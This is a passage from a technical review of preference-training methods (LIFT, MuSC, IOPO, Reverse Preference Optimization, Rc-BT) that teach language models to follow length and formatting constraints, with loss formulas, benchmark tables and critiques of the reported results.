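| Llama 2 70B Chat | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% | 7.58 → 7.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% | 7.11 → 6.99 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.8% → 22.7% | 26.3% → 26.5% | 8.38 → 8.32 |

Six of the twelve scores rose and six fell. Yuan and colleagues conclude that LIFT does no harm, but the main text of the conference version cites only the improvements in the ordinary win rate for Llama 2 Chat and the length-controlled win rate for the two Llama 3 models. It omits drops of 2.8 points for Llama 2 Chat and 3.1 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MT-Bench's maths, coding and reasoning questions, the score fell from 5.30 to 4.77 for Llama 2 70B and from 5.03 to 4.70 for its Chat version, though the question sets are small and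 the drops may be noise. The results rule out a large general loss of quality but not a small one.

The length-controlled score still depends on reply length. Yuan and colleagues moved the score of the LIFT version of Llama 3 8B Instruct between 23% and 29% by asking it for replies of different lengths. This supports their argument that a prompt should state the desired length, since correcting the score afterwards doesn't fully remove the advantage of choosing a favourable length.

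### M-LIFT: several constraints at once

LIFT adds one constraint at a time. In *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning*, Sun and colleagues extended it to several constraints and used this extension, M-LIFT, as a baseline for their own method.

For each original pair, a program picks several types of constraint at random and fills in the details so that one reply meets all of them and the other breaks at least one. It does this once in favour of each reply. Suppose the annotators chose the 180-word hiking reply with a list over the 90-word reply without one:

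| Added constraints | 180 words, list | 90 words, no list | Chosen reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80 words, with a bulleted list | meets both | breaks the second | 180 words | kept |
| At most 100 words, without a bulleted list | breaks both | meets both | 90 words | reversed |

The program doesn't use cases in which each reply breaks a different constraint. Some combinations are also impossible. For example, the 180-word reply meets any minimum length that the 90-word reply meets, so the program needs another type of constraint to favour the 90-word reply.

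The training data consists of the original pair and the two new examples. M-LIFT relies on reversal more than LIFT does, because it aims to make a reversed example from every pair, while LIFT makes one only if the annotators chose the longer reply. In half of LIFT's new examples, both replies meet the added constraints, and the label follows the annotators' judgement. M-LIFT has no such examples. The program's check determines the labels of all its new examples, so the model learns which content people prefer only from the original pairs.

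### The case against reversal, and for it

Sun and colleagues object that reversing the label "may invert semantic preferences and degrade model performance". The annotators preferred the long hiking reply, perhaps because it mentioned drinking water, and the reversed example trains the model to prefer the reply that didn't mention it. The model might learn to follow the length limit, but it might instead learn that drinking water is unimportant.

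A simple reward model shows when this is likely to happen. Suppose the model gives the long reply a lead of $m$ for general quality and subtracts a penalty $p$ from any reply that breaks the limit. The original pair has a margin of $m$, and the reversed pair has a margin of $p - m$ in favour of the short reply. With the Bradley–Terry loss, an example with margin $z$ pushes that margin up with a strength of $1 - \sigma(z)$. The original pair therefore pushes $m$ up, and the reversed pair pushes it down. With $m = 0.5$, the strengths are:

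| Example | Margin | Effect on $m$ | Strength if $p = 0$ | Strength if $p = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | $m$ | up | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Reversed pair | $p - m$ | down | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| LIFT: both replies meet the limit | $m$ | up | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| M-LIFT: only the long reply meets the constraints | $m + p$ | up | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Before the model has learned a penalty for breaking the constraint, the reversed pair weakens its preference for quality more than the original pair strengthens it. Once the penalty is large, the reversed pair hardly affects that preference. The damage should therefore be greatest for constraints that are hard for the model to detect, because it can't learn a reliable penalty for breaking them. After the model has learned the penalty, LIFT's other new example still reinforces the human ranking, while its counterpart in M-LIFT has almost no such effect.

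The argument for reversing the label is that an explicit instruction should outrank a general preference, especially one that the annotators formed without seeing the limit. A 180-word reply is useless to someone filling in a form with a 100-word maximum, however good its contents are. Yuan and colleagues take this view and treat the limit as a hard constraint. The original pair stays in the training data, so the model still learns that the long reply is better when the prompt sets no limit.

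This is convincing for the form, but the algorithm applies the same rule to near misses. If it draws a limit of 175 words for the hiking pair, the long reply exceeds the limit by 5 words and loses to a reply half its length. Many people would forgive the 5 words if the long reply were clearly more useful. The rule ignores the size of the violation and the gap in quality.

AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI can't settle the dispute, because they also treat every violation as an automatic loss. Settling it would require people to compare the replies knowing the limit, and neither team reports such a test. The best evidence from LIFT is indirect. Its replies within the limit won about as often as those from ordinary DPO, and its scores on ordinary prompts were mixed. Sun and colleagues found small losses in quality with M-LIFT, but M-LIFT depends more on reversal, so this finding may not apply to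 LIFT.

Later methods do not reverse the label. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* compares prompts instead of replies. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 8,732 prompts so that each asks for a reply with exactly as many words as its existing one. They then trained models without preference pairs, using a reward for coming close to the requested length.

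## Changing the instructions to obtain new pairs, late 2024 to May 2025

LIFT keeps two existing replies and sometimes reverses the order in which people ranked them. Developers can avoid conflicting with human rankings by obtaining new replies. In the simplest method, they give a model the same request with and without a constraint. They then add both replies to the training data under the constrained prompt, marking the reply generated from that prompt as chosen and the other as rejected.

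For the hiking request, the constraint might be "Use a bulleted list". Nobody compares the two replies. The label depends on the expectation that a model produces a list more often when the prompt asks for one. Suppose it does so 80% of the time with the constraint and 20% of the time without:

| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Share of pairs | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a list | has no list | 64% | teaches the constraint |
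| has a list | has a list | 16% | teaches nothing about the constraint |
| has no list | has no list | 16% | teaches nothing about the constraint |
| has no list | has a list | 4% | teaches the opposite |

A program can remove the last three kinds of pair when the constraint is verifiable, but not for a constraint such as "Use a warm tone".

One model writes both replies, so their general quality should be similar unless the constraint itself makes the answer worse. In Mittal's experiments, a constraint on form had this effect on school arithmetic. With such a constraint, the recipe would often label a well-formatted wrong answer as the better reply and a correct one as the worse.

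### MuSC: dropping some of the constraints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, extended the recipe to prompts with several constraints. The model they want to improve also produces all the data, in four steps:

1. Split the prompt into separate constraints.
2. Drop 30% of the constraints at random, but never the first, which usually sets the task.
3. Write one prompt from the full set of constraints and another from the reduced set.
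4. Generate a reply to each prompt. The reply to the full prompt is chosen and the reply to the reduced prompt is rejected.

Huang and colleagues kept prompts with three to ten constraints and removed pairs with identical replies. They don't describe checking whether the chosen reply meets the constraints, and their example shows why a check might help. The full prompt asks for a four-line poem about a night scene, with five words per line and no mention of the moon or stars. The reduced prompt omits the line count and the ban on the moon and stars.

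| Constraint | Chosen poem | Rejected poem |
|---|---|---|
| Four lines | meets it | breaks it (three lines) |
| Five words per line | meets it | meets it |
| Night scene | meets it | meets it |
| No moon or stars | breaks it ("Moonlight") | breaks it ("Stars") |

The label is correct about the number of lines, but training on this pair also raises the probability of a poem that opens with a forbidden word.

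MuSC tries to reduce this problem by weighting each token (a word or part of a word) separately. The weights come from entropy, which is high when the model considers many next tokens plausible and low when it strongly favours a few:

$$H_t(x) = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the reply up to position $t$, and the sum covers every possible next token $v$. The weight compares the entropy under the full prompt with the entropy under the reduced prompt:

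$$w_t = \begin{cases} \min\big(2,\; H_t(x_{\text{full}})\,/\,H_t(x_{\text{reduced}})\big) & \text{in the chosen reply} \\ \min\big(2,\; H_t(x_{\text{reduced}})\,/\,H_t(x_{\text{full}})\big) & \text{in the rejected reply} \end{cases}$$

The DPO loss then multiplies each token's log ratio by its weight and sums the results. If the entropy at a position is 0.6 under the full prompt and 1.2 under the reduced prompt, the weight is 0.5 in a chosen reply and 2 in a rejected one.

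The paper's explanation is puzzling. Huang and colleagues argue that a token fits the dropped constraint if the model is confident under the full prompt and unsure under the reduced one, and that such a token needs more weight in the rejected reply. But training lowers the probability of tokens in the rejected reply, so this weighting would penalise the tokens that fit the constraint. The formula makes more sense than the explanation because entropy describes all the candidate tokens at a position, not just the one in the reply. Low entropy under the full prompt means the constraint leaves few suitable tokens. The model wrote the rejected reply without the constraint, so it may well have used a token outside that set.

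### MuSC's results

Huang and colleagues trained two models on data from either 2,000 existing prompts or prompts that the model had generated itself. GPT-4o judged all four tests. The CFBench and FollowBench figures are the share of prompts whose reply met every constraint, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model and training prompts | CFBench | FollowBench | ComplexBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
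|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, before | 24% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| existing prompts | 30% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 23.7% |
| self-generated prompts | 32% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct, before | 36% | 59.8% | 67.2% | 15.5% |
| existing prompts | 44% | 62.7% | 70.0% | 20.3% |
| self-generated prompts | 42% | 62.6% | 69.4% | 20.1% |

The gains are consistent, but their exact size is uncertain. The paper gives a CFBench score of 30% in one table and 34% in another for what appears to be the same Llama run, with identical AlpacaEval results in both.

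The token weights mattered most for general quality. Without them, the Llama model's AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0% with existing prompts and 21.5% with self-generated ones, close to its starting score. CFBench fell from 32% to 28% with self-generated prompts and did not change with existing ones.

Changing the prompt also worked better than sampling several replies to one prompt. In Self-Reward, which uses sampling, the model grades its own replies and learns from the grades. Self-Reward raised the Llama model's CFBench score only to 26% or 27%, and its FollowBench score fell slightly. Huang and colleagues blame the model's weak judgement of complex replies and the small differences between replies to the same prompt.

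They also tried replacing constraints with their opposites, or with unrelated constraints, to obtain the rejected reply:

| Change behind the rejected reply | Llama, CFBench | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, CFBench | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop constraints | 34% | 23.4% | 43% | 19.3% |
| Use opposite constraints | 28% | 18.9% | 37% | 17.8% |
| Use unrelated constraints | 28% | 20.5% | 39% | 19.1% |

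Huang and colleagues conclude that the other two changes produce rejected replies that are too different from the chosen ones. The comparison may be unfair, because the Qwen scores for dropping constraints are identical to those of a version with token weights, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether the other versions also had weights. Sun and colleagues later used MuSC as a baseline for their own method.

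### IOPO: two prompts and two replies

MuSC uses the reply to the altered prompt only as a bad example. *IOPO* (Input-Output Preference Optimization; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also uses it as a good reply to the altered prompt. Each training example, $\langle x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 \rangle$, contains two prompts with slightly different constraints, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a reply that fits each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. For example, $x_1$ could ask for at least 120 words on what to pack and $x_2$ for at most 100, with the 180-word reply as $y_1$ and the 90-word reply as $y_2$.

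The format resembles that of Contrast Instructions, whose paired prompts called for different content, but here the two prompts differ only in their constraints.

Zhang and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to groups. The two matching combinations, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, should together score higher than the two mismatched ones, $(x_1, y_2)$ and $(x_2, y_1)$. The paper writes the loss as the average of two long expressions, which simplifies to

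$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \rho(x_1,y_1) + \log \rho(x_2,y_2) - \log \rho(x_1,y_2) - \log \rho(x_2,y_1)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The four terms can form two comparisons between replies, one for each prompt, or two comparisons between prompts, one for each reply. Both groupings give the same total, so the "input preference" and "output preference" in the method's name describe the same quantity.

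If a reward is again mostly a term for the prompt plus a term for the general quality of the reply, $f(x) + g(y)$, these terms cancel in that quantity because each prompt and each reply appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The loss then stays at 0.69, the value for a coin flip, and a model can lower it only by learning which reply suits which prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms also cancel, unlike in Yin and colleagues' comparisons across prompts.

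IOPO can under-correct a failure on one prompt when the model does well on the other. If the margin in favour of the right reply is 3 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, the total is 2, and IOPO pushes both margins up with a strength of only 0.12. Separate DPO losses would push the $x_2$ margin up with a strength of 0.73.

### IOPO's results

For training data, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-72B-Instruct expand simple prompts into 119,345 complex ones with an average of 4.4 constraints each. They call this dataset TRACE. Human annotators checked its separate test set of 1,042 prompts but not the training set.

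The table compares IOPO with ordinary DPO and with two reduced versions of IOPO that use the same four-part examples. One compares only the replies, and the other compares only the prompts. IFEval scores are strict prompt-level accuracy, and TRACE scores are for prompts with several constraints.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | Replies only | Prompts only | IOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, TRACE | 54.5% | 67.2% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
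| Qwen2 7B, IFEval | 51.6% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 55.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, CFBench | 39.1% | 45.1% | 46.8% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, ComplexBench | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE | 52.9% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 74.3% | 71.5% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CFBench | 35.7% | 48.1% | 48.3% | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ComplexBench | 63.2% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 69.2% | 71.8% |

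IOPO beat DPO on every test, by 1 to 2 points on most and by about 7 on IFEval. The IFEval result is the most convincing because a program checks the replies.

Much of the improvement on IFEval seems to come from the examples rather than the loss. The version that compares only replies is essentially DPO on the new examples, and it accounts for 6.4 of Llama's 6.7 points and 4.0 of Qwen's 7.2. On TRACE, however, neither reduced version beat DPO by more than 0.4 points, while the full method gained at least 1.5.

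Zhang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same number of tokens as IOPO, and IOPO still did better. However, IOPO needed twice as much memory as DPO, and training took 34 hours instead of 26, because every example requires four calculations of a reply's probability.

### Noise from partly compliant replies

These methods work best when the chosen reply meets every constraint, which becomes less likely as constraints are added. Developers who sample several replies often settle for the one that meets the most constraints.

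Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different team from MuSC's, explain in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* why it is risky to rank replies by how many constraints they meet. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F. The chosen reply meets A, B, C and D, and the rejected reply meets D, E and F. The chosen reply wins by four to three, but training on the pair also teaches the model to prefer breaking E and F. The totals differ by only one, although the replies disagree on five constraints. If each reply met a different three constraints, they would tie, and developers would discard the pair.

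To see how common this is, Huang and colleagues sampled five replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 5,000 prompts:

| Source of the pair | Replies have different totals | Chosen reply is no worse on any constraint | Chosen reply meets all, under 5 constraints | Chosen reply meets all, 5 or more constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replies | 77% | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Best reply corrected by GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 81% | 28% |

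Correction by a stronger model helped with short lists of constraints but did little for long ones.

### Reverse Preference Optimization

The solution of Huang and colleagues is to leave the replies alone and edit the prompt. A language model judges whether each reply meets each constraint. It then replaces every constraint that the intended chosen reply breaks with the opposite constraint. (The paper abbreviates the method's name to RPO, which also stands for Yin and colleagues' Relative Preference Optimization.)

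Suppose the hiking prompt asks for at least 120 words, a bulleted list and no commas. Reply A has 180 words, a list and several commas. Reply B has 90 words, no list and no commas.

| Constraints in the prompt | A meets | B meets | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: at least 120 words, a bulleted list, no commas | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | A |
| Reversed for A: at least 120 words, a bulleted list, at least one comma | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A |
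| Reversed for B: fewer than 120 words, no bulleted list, no commas | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |

Ordinary DPO would train on the first row and reward A despite its commas. Reverse Preference Optimization trains on the other two rows, where the chosen reply meets every constraint. It also meets three more constraints than the rejected reply, compared with one more in the first row.

The two new rows have the same form as an IOPO example, with two prompts and a matching reply for each. They have opposite labels, so they teach the model little about which reply is better in general. LIFT's new examples can have opposite labels too, but LIFT also keeps the human-labelled original.

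The loss treats the rows as separate pairs. Write $x_A$ for the prompt in the second row and $g$ for the number of constraints on which the replies differ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(x_A, y_A) - \beta \log \rho(x_A, y_B) - \gamma g\big)$$

The last term increases the required margin when the replies differ more. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.05$, the term is 0.15 in this example.

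### Gains over DPO

Huang and colleagues built their training data from conversations of up to five turns, in which GPT-4o-mini played both a user and an assistant with a set of rules. They tested the trained models on SysBench, which uses the same kind of conversation, and on the English and Chinese parts of Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns. The scores are averages of several measures.

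| Model | SysBench, before | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, reversal | Multi-IF, before | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

The gains over DPO range from 1 to 7 points on SysBench and from 2 to 3 on Multi-IF. Reversal turned the same sampled replies into about 20,000 pairs instead of 5,000, but the gains don't come from having more data, because reversal with only 5,000 pairs still beat DPO with 20,000. The extra margin isn't the main cause either, since the Llama 8B model scored 65.5 on SysBench without it, still 3 points above DPO.

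Every chosen reply is fully compliant only if the judge and the reversals are correct. Huang and colleagues examined 500 reversed constraints by hand:

| Result | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.2% | "must not exceed 200 words" becomes "must exceed 200 words" |
| Slight error | 4.0% | a ban on slang becomes encouragement to use it |
| Wrong | 8.4% | "must end with an exclamation mark" becomes "must end with a period" |
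| Not reversible | 2.4% | "The target audience is high school girls" |

In the third row, a reply that ends with a question mark breaks both the old constraint and the new one. If 89% of reversals are acceptable and errors are independent, all the reversals are acceptable in 80% of prompts with two reversals and 71% of prompts with three.

The prompt for the reversing model wrongly gives "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three" and labels the correct answer, "at most two", as incorrect. The chosen reply still complies with the reversed instruction because it has two or fewer. But a rejected reply with exactly three would comply too, so the pair would no longer teach that constraint.

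### The study with 48,000 prompts

Reversal both makes the chosen reply fully compliant and widens the gap between the replies. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did not study reversal, but their experiments in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* help to separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues wrote programs to check 23 types of constraint that are not in IFEval, such as alliteration, an exact number of parentheses, or a one-line summary at the end. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then wrote about 48,000 prompts, each combining four, five or six compatible constraints. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 64 replies to each prompt, and the programs counted how many constraints each reply met, so Kim and colleagues could choose exactly how many the chosen and rejected replies met. They trained the 8B model with DPO on datasets of equal size and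 measured how often its replies met all the constraints in an IFEval prompt. Before training, the figure was 71.7%.

| Gap between the replies | Chosen meets 4 of 4 | Chosen meets 3 of 4 | Chosen meets 5 of 5 | Chosen meets 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 constraints | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 2 constraints | 77.4% | 78.7% | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| 1 constraint | 74.1% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.8% |

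A wider gap helped in every column, but a fully compliant chosen reply brought no clear benefit at any gap. The second result is a problem for the argument about noise. In some pairs, the chosen reply meets three of four constraints and the rejected reply meets two. If constraints failed at random, half of these rejected replies would meet the constraint that the chosen reply breaks. The real share is probably lower, because both replies tend to fail the hardest constraints. Yet these pairs worked as well as pairs with the same gap and a fully compliant chosen reply.

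Reversal may therefore help mainly by widening the gap. An experiment by Huang, Lin and colleagues also suggests this. They trained on 5,000 reversed pairs at a time and measured how often replies on SysBench met every constraint. The score was 69.9% with gaps of three or more and 70.3% with gaps of two, but only 67.7% with gaps of one. DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs reached 66.7%, though this comparison is inexact because they didn't match the gaps in the two kinds of data.

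Kim and colleagues also mixed wide and narrow gaps, with unclear results. Adding narrower gaps raised the IFEval score from 78.5% to 80.0% for prompts with four constraints but lowered it from 78.9% to 78.5% for prompts with five.

### Shared openings and difficult prompts

Two replies that begin with the same text and then diverge might show the model more precisely where one went wrong. Kim and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to obtain such pairs. The model writes a reply in chunks and tries several continuations of each chunk, and the search explores the promising branches more. Two replies that split at the same point form a pair.

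Pairs with a shared opening gave better IFEval scores than independently sampled pairs in 19 of 24 comparisons, usually by less than a point. The benefit was largest when the two replies met nearly the same number of constraints. When the chosen reply met all four constraints and the rejected reply met three, sharing an opening raised the score from 76.7% to 79.6%. When the chosen reply met three and the rejected reply met none, it lowered the score from 80.1% to 79.4%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the improvement usually doesn't justify the extra computation.

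Training on prompts with more constraints did not improve scores, even on a harder test. With independently sampled pairs and a gap of two, models trained on prompts with four, five and six constraints scored 79.4%, 78.6% and 76.7% on IFEval. On a test with six constraints per prompt, they scored 14.8%, 13.6% and 12.9%. The decline on the six-constraint test disappeared only with shared openings and a gap of three, where all three models scored about 14.4%.

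Difficulty may not explain the whole decline, because the same gap was a smaller fraction of the task on harder prompts. At a gap of two, the rejected reply met one of four constraints on the easiest prompts but three of six on the hardest.

The rejected replies were again essential. Training the model only to imitate the chosen replies barely raised the share of four-constraint test prompts on which it met every constraint, from 27.8% to 28.2%. DPO on the same data raised it to 36.7%.

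### Replies, labels and errors

| Method | Who writes the replies | What determines the label | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | mostly human volunteers | a word count | the shorter reply may be much worse |
| Prompting with and without a constraint | a model | which prompt produced the reply | the chosen reply may break the constraint, or the rejected reply may meet it by chance |
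| MuSC | the model in training | which prompt produced the reply | the same, plus mistakes in splitting and rewriting the prompt |
| IOPO | a larger model | which prompt the reply belongs to | a reply may suit both prompts or neither |
| Reverse Preference Optimization | a model of 8 billion parameters | a model's judgement of each constraint | wrong judgements and faulty reversals |
| The 48,000-prompt study | the model in training | a program's count of constraints met | the program ignores the rest of the reply |

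The program's labels are the most reliable, but they cover only verifiable constraints. MuSC, IOPO and Reverse Preference Optimization can also handle constraints on tone or content, but they depend on a model's output at some stage. Errors are easier to find in Reverse Preference Optimization than in MuSC. A faulty reversal is visible in the prompt, so a person can count such errors in a sample, as Huang, Lin and colleagues did, whereas finding errors in MuSC requires someone to check each reply against each constraint.

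Apart from LIFT, none of these methods uses a human ranking of the replies. This means that the new labels can't contradict an old one, but also that there is no old label to measure semantic quality against. The available evidence on quality comes from general tests of the trained models. AlpacaEval scores rose after training with MuSC. After Reverse Preference Optimization, Llama 3.1 8B's score on AlignBench, a test of general ability in Chinese, barely changed, from 5.34 to 5.31. Its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 87.5% to 88.1%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 84.3%.

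## Comparing two prompts for the same response, February to May 2025

Developers can keep human-ranked replies without contradicting the ranking if they compare prompts instead of replies. An intra-sample comparison shows which of two prompts a single reply fits better. For example, the 90-word hiking reply fits a request for at most 100 words better than a request for at least 120, whatever the annotators thought of its content. Contrast Instructions used such comparisons in 2023 to test reward models, which did no better than chance.

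In February 2025, Cai, Zhu and colleagues proposed training on comparisons between two prompts for the same response, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. Their method, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT), adds a word limit to a prompt and compares the modified prompt with the original. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The figures below come from its May 2025 revision.

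### Reward models that barely use the prompt

Cai and colleagues first measured how much ordinary reward models depend on the prompt. They trained six models on OpenAssistant pairs, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a random prompt from another pair. The table shows how often three of the models still scored the human-preferred reply higher.

| Model | Real prompt | "Empty prompt" | Random prompt |
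|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | 62.8% | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.0% | 62.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 57.9% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

The three models chose the same reply at least 85% of the time after the prompt changed. Length explains much of this. They chose the human-preferred reply 88% to 96% of the time when it was at least 100 words longer than the other reply, but only 9% to 18% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter.

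An ordinary test partly hides the problem, because about 60% of the preferred replies in it were the longer ones. Cai and colleagues therefore built two new tests from the same pairs:

- In the quality test, GPT-4o rewrote both replies twice, so that the preferred reply is shorter than its rival in one version and longer in the other. A model that always picks the longer reply scores 50%. Twenty volunteers judged ten items each on content alone and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time.
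- In the length test, both replies are rewrites of the preferred reply, with similar content but different lengths. The prompt contains a word limit that only one of them meets.

The ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61% on the quality test and 49% to 53% on the length test. They gave longer replies higher scores, so they could detect length, but they didn't use it to check whether a reply met a length limit.

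Training on replies with word limits, as in LIFT, raised the length score to between 85% and 95%. Cai and colleagues conclude that this lowered quality, but of twelve such training runs, six scored below the ordinary reward model on the quality test and six scored above it. Reversing labels may itself slightly lower quality. Averaged over four models, the quality score was 57.6% with reversed labels, 59.2% with limits that agreed with the human label, and 58.6% without any limits.

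### The response-conditioned formula

Rc-BT keeps the reward model and changes what it compares. For a fixed reply $y$, the probability that prompt $x_1$ suits it better than prompt $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1, y) - r(x_2, y)\big)$$

Each human-labelled pair provides two such comparisons. For the preferred reply, a program adds a limit that the reply breaks, and the original prompt should win. For the rejected reply, it adds a limit that the reply meets, and the prompt with the limit should win. With the hiking pair:

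| Reply | Prompt that should win | Prompt that should lose |
|---|---|---|
| 180 words, preferred | original | original, "using 100 words or less" |
| 90 words, rejected | original, "using 120 words or less" | original |

The limits can also be minimums, such as "200 words or more". Write $x^-$ for the prompt whose limit the preferred reply breaks and $x^+$ for the prompt whose limit the rejected reply meets. The loss is

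$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x^-, y_w)\big)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x^+, y_l) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. Training also includes the original pairs with the ordinary loss.

The label for the 180-word reply is hard to dispute, because the reply breaks a limit in one prompt and nothing in the other. The label for the 90-word reply is more of a convention. That reply meets every requirement of the original prompt, so a person might say it serves both prompts equally well, but Rc-BT favours its pairing with the length-limited prompt because it meets an extra requirement there.

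### What cancels when the reply stays fixed

Suppose again that a reward contains a term for the prompt, $f(x)$, and a term for the general quality of the reply, $g(y)$, and add a term $s(x,y)$ for how well the two fit together. The comparisons in this and the previous two sections then differ in what they can teach:

| Comparison | Cancels | Remains |
|---|---|---|
| Two replies to one prompt (LIFT) | $f$ | $g$ and $s$ |
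| Two prompts for one reply (Rc-BT) | $g$ | $f$ and $s$ |
| Two prompts with two replies (IOPO) | $f$ and $g$ | $s$ |

LIFT's reversed labels push against $g$. Rc-BT avoids this because both sides of the comparison have the same reply, but $f$ no longer cancels, so a model can lower the loss by scoring some prompts higher than others without considering the reply.

An experiment with half of the data shows that this happens. If training includes only preferred replies with broken limits, the prompt with a limit always loses. If it includes only rejected replies with limits that they meet, the prompt with a limit always wins. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were:

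| Data added to the original pairs | Quality test | Length test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 49.0% |
| Preferred replies with broken limits | 52.1% | 33.7% |
| Rejected replies with limits they meet | 58.5% | 37.2% |
| Both | 72.4% | 93.3% |

After training on broken limits alone, the model gave lower scores whenever a prompt contained a limit, even if the reply met it. Cai and colleagues report a similar bias after training on only the other half. When training includes both halves, the presence of a limit no longer indicates which prompt should win, so the model has to use other information.

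The paper describes the length scores in the middle rows as close to 50%, but 34% is well below chance. A bias about prompts can't explain this, because both replies in the length test answer the same prompt and the bias cancels out. The model must have come to favour the reply that broke the limit, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Results for reward models

The next table compares Rc-BT with an ordinary reward model and two other methods. ODIN adds terms to the training objective to separate length from quality. LIFT-plus, by Cai and colleagues, is a version of LIFT that includes minimum lengths.

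| Model | Quality, ordinary | Quality, ODIN | Quality, Rc-BT | Length, ordinary | Length, LIFT-plus | Length, Rc-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 51.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 49.0% | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Rc-BT raised the quality score by 10 to 17 points across six models, including three that their developers had not instruction-tuned. The gains were smaller, at 3 to 6 points, when Cai and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, another human preference dataset, and kept the same tests.

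The size of the quality gain is surprising because $g$ cancels in the new comparisons. Cai and colleagues suggest that training on explicit length limits teaches the model to recognise length and so to separate it from quality. When they rewrote one reply at three lengths without changing its meaning, the Rc-BT model's scores stayed fairly level, while the ordinary model's rose with length.

The choice of labels may also help. Rc-BT's data always ranks the original prompt above the other prompt for the preferred reply and below it for the rejected one. Training therefore tends to raise $r(x, y_w)$ and lower $r(x, y_l)$, which is consistent with the human label.

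Because only preferred replies break limits in this arrangement, a model could learn that a limit counts against good replies and in favour of bad ones. If a model succeeds on the length test, this is unlikely to be all it has learned, because the two replies there have similar quality. But it could still pass by preferring short replies whenever the prompt contains "or less", without using the number.

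To check this, Cai and colleagues took pairs in which the preferred reply was shorter and raised the length limit step by step, from below both replies' lengths to above both. The gap between the two scores should widen while only the shorter reply complies, then return to its starting value. They report that this happened with Rc-BT, but that with LIFT-plus the gap did not return to its starting value. Rc-BT therefore seems to have taught the models to use the number in the limit.

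The method also reduced a bias towards certain formats. On multiple-choice questions with formatting requirements, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 3 to 7 points for two Qwen models.

### Results for language models

Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO and called it Rc-DPO. GPT-4o compared each trained model's replies with those of the model before preference training. The win rates below are the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply, so ties lower them. All results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval prompts, first with no length limit and then with "or less" and "or more" limits that averaged 180 words.

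| Training | Wins, no limit | Words, no limit | Wins, "or less" | Words, "or less" | Wins, "or more" | Words, "or more" |
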